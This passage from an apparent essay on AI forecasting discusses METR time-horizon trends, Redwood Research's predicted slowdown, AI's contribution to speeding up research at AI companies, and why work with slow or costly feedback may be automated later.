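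The best evidence for a slowdown comes from horizons at 80% success. In February, one commenter on the post saw three phases in METR's 80% chart: near-stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another commenter noted that the 50% and 80% horizons had previously risen together, which made the change surprising. A third suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% readings. Naam's figures for work inside OpenAI also show slow growth at 80% success. The forecast may still be right about reliable performance, and it puts a full return to the old pace in 2027.

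Redwood Research had also expected slower growth, though without relying on the share of compute. In August 2025 it forecast that the task-completion horizon would double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5, that pace gives about 15 hours by November 2026, well short of a work week.

One explanation for the missing slowdown is that reinforcement learning still had room to grow. Another is AI's contribution to research, which *METR Time Horizons* had said could speed up progress. The post guessed that models with six-month horizons, which it expected in early 2028 if the fast trend continued, could roughly double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of progress had already roughly doubled, when the longest horizons of public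 models were about a week. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speedup. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The forecast was wrong, but the arithmetic behind it still applies, since reinforcement learning's share of compute can't grow forever. Predicting when the slowdown would come required knowing how large that share was, how fast it was rising and what else was improving, and companies don't publish most of that.

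### From costly feedback to a forecast

There is good reason to expect slower gains in work where feedback is slow or requires an expert. If two jobs require similar skills, but a program can check one in a minute and only an expert can judge the other after a month, agents will probably get good at the first sooner. METR's finding that agents lag at designing evaluations fits this.

The expectation doesn't include a date. Suppose useful feedback on some job takes a thousand times as much compute as feedback on programming. If agents could learn the job only from that feedback, and effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year, developers could generate the same amount of it about three years later than for programming. If most of the skill carried over from programming, the delay might be a few months. If the results took five years to appear and there was no substitute for them, extra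 compute wouldn't shorten the wait. The compute needed for feedback and the time the job takes a person are the same in all three cases.
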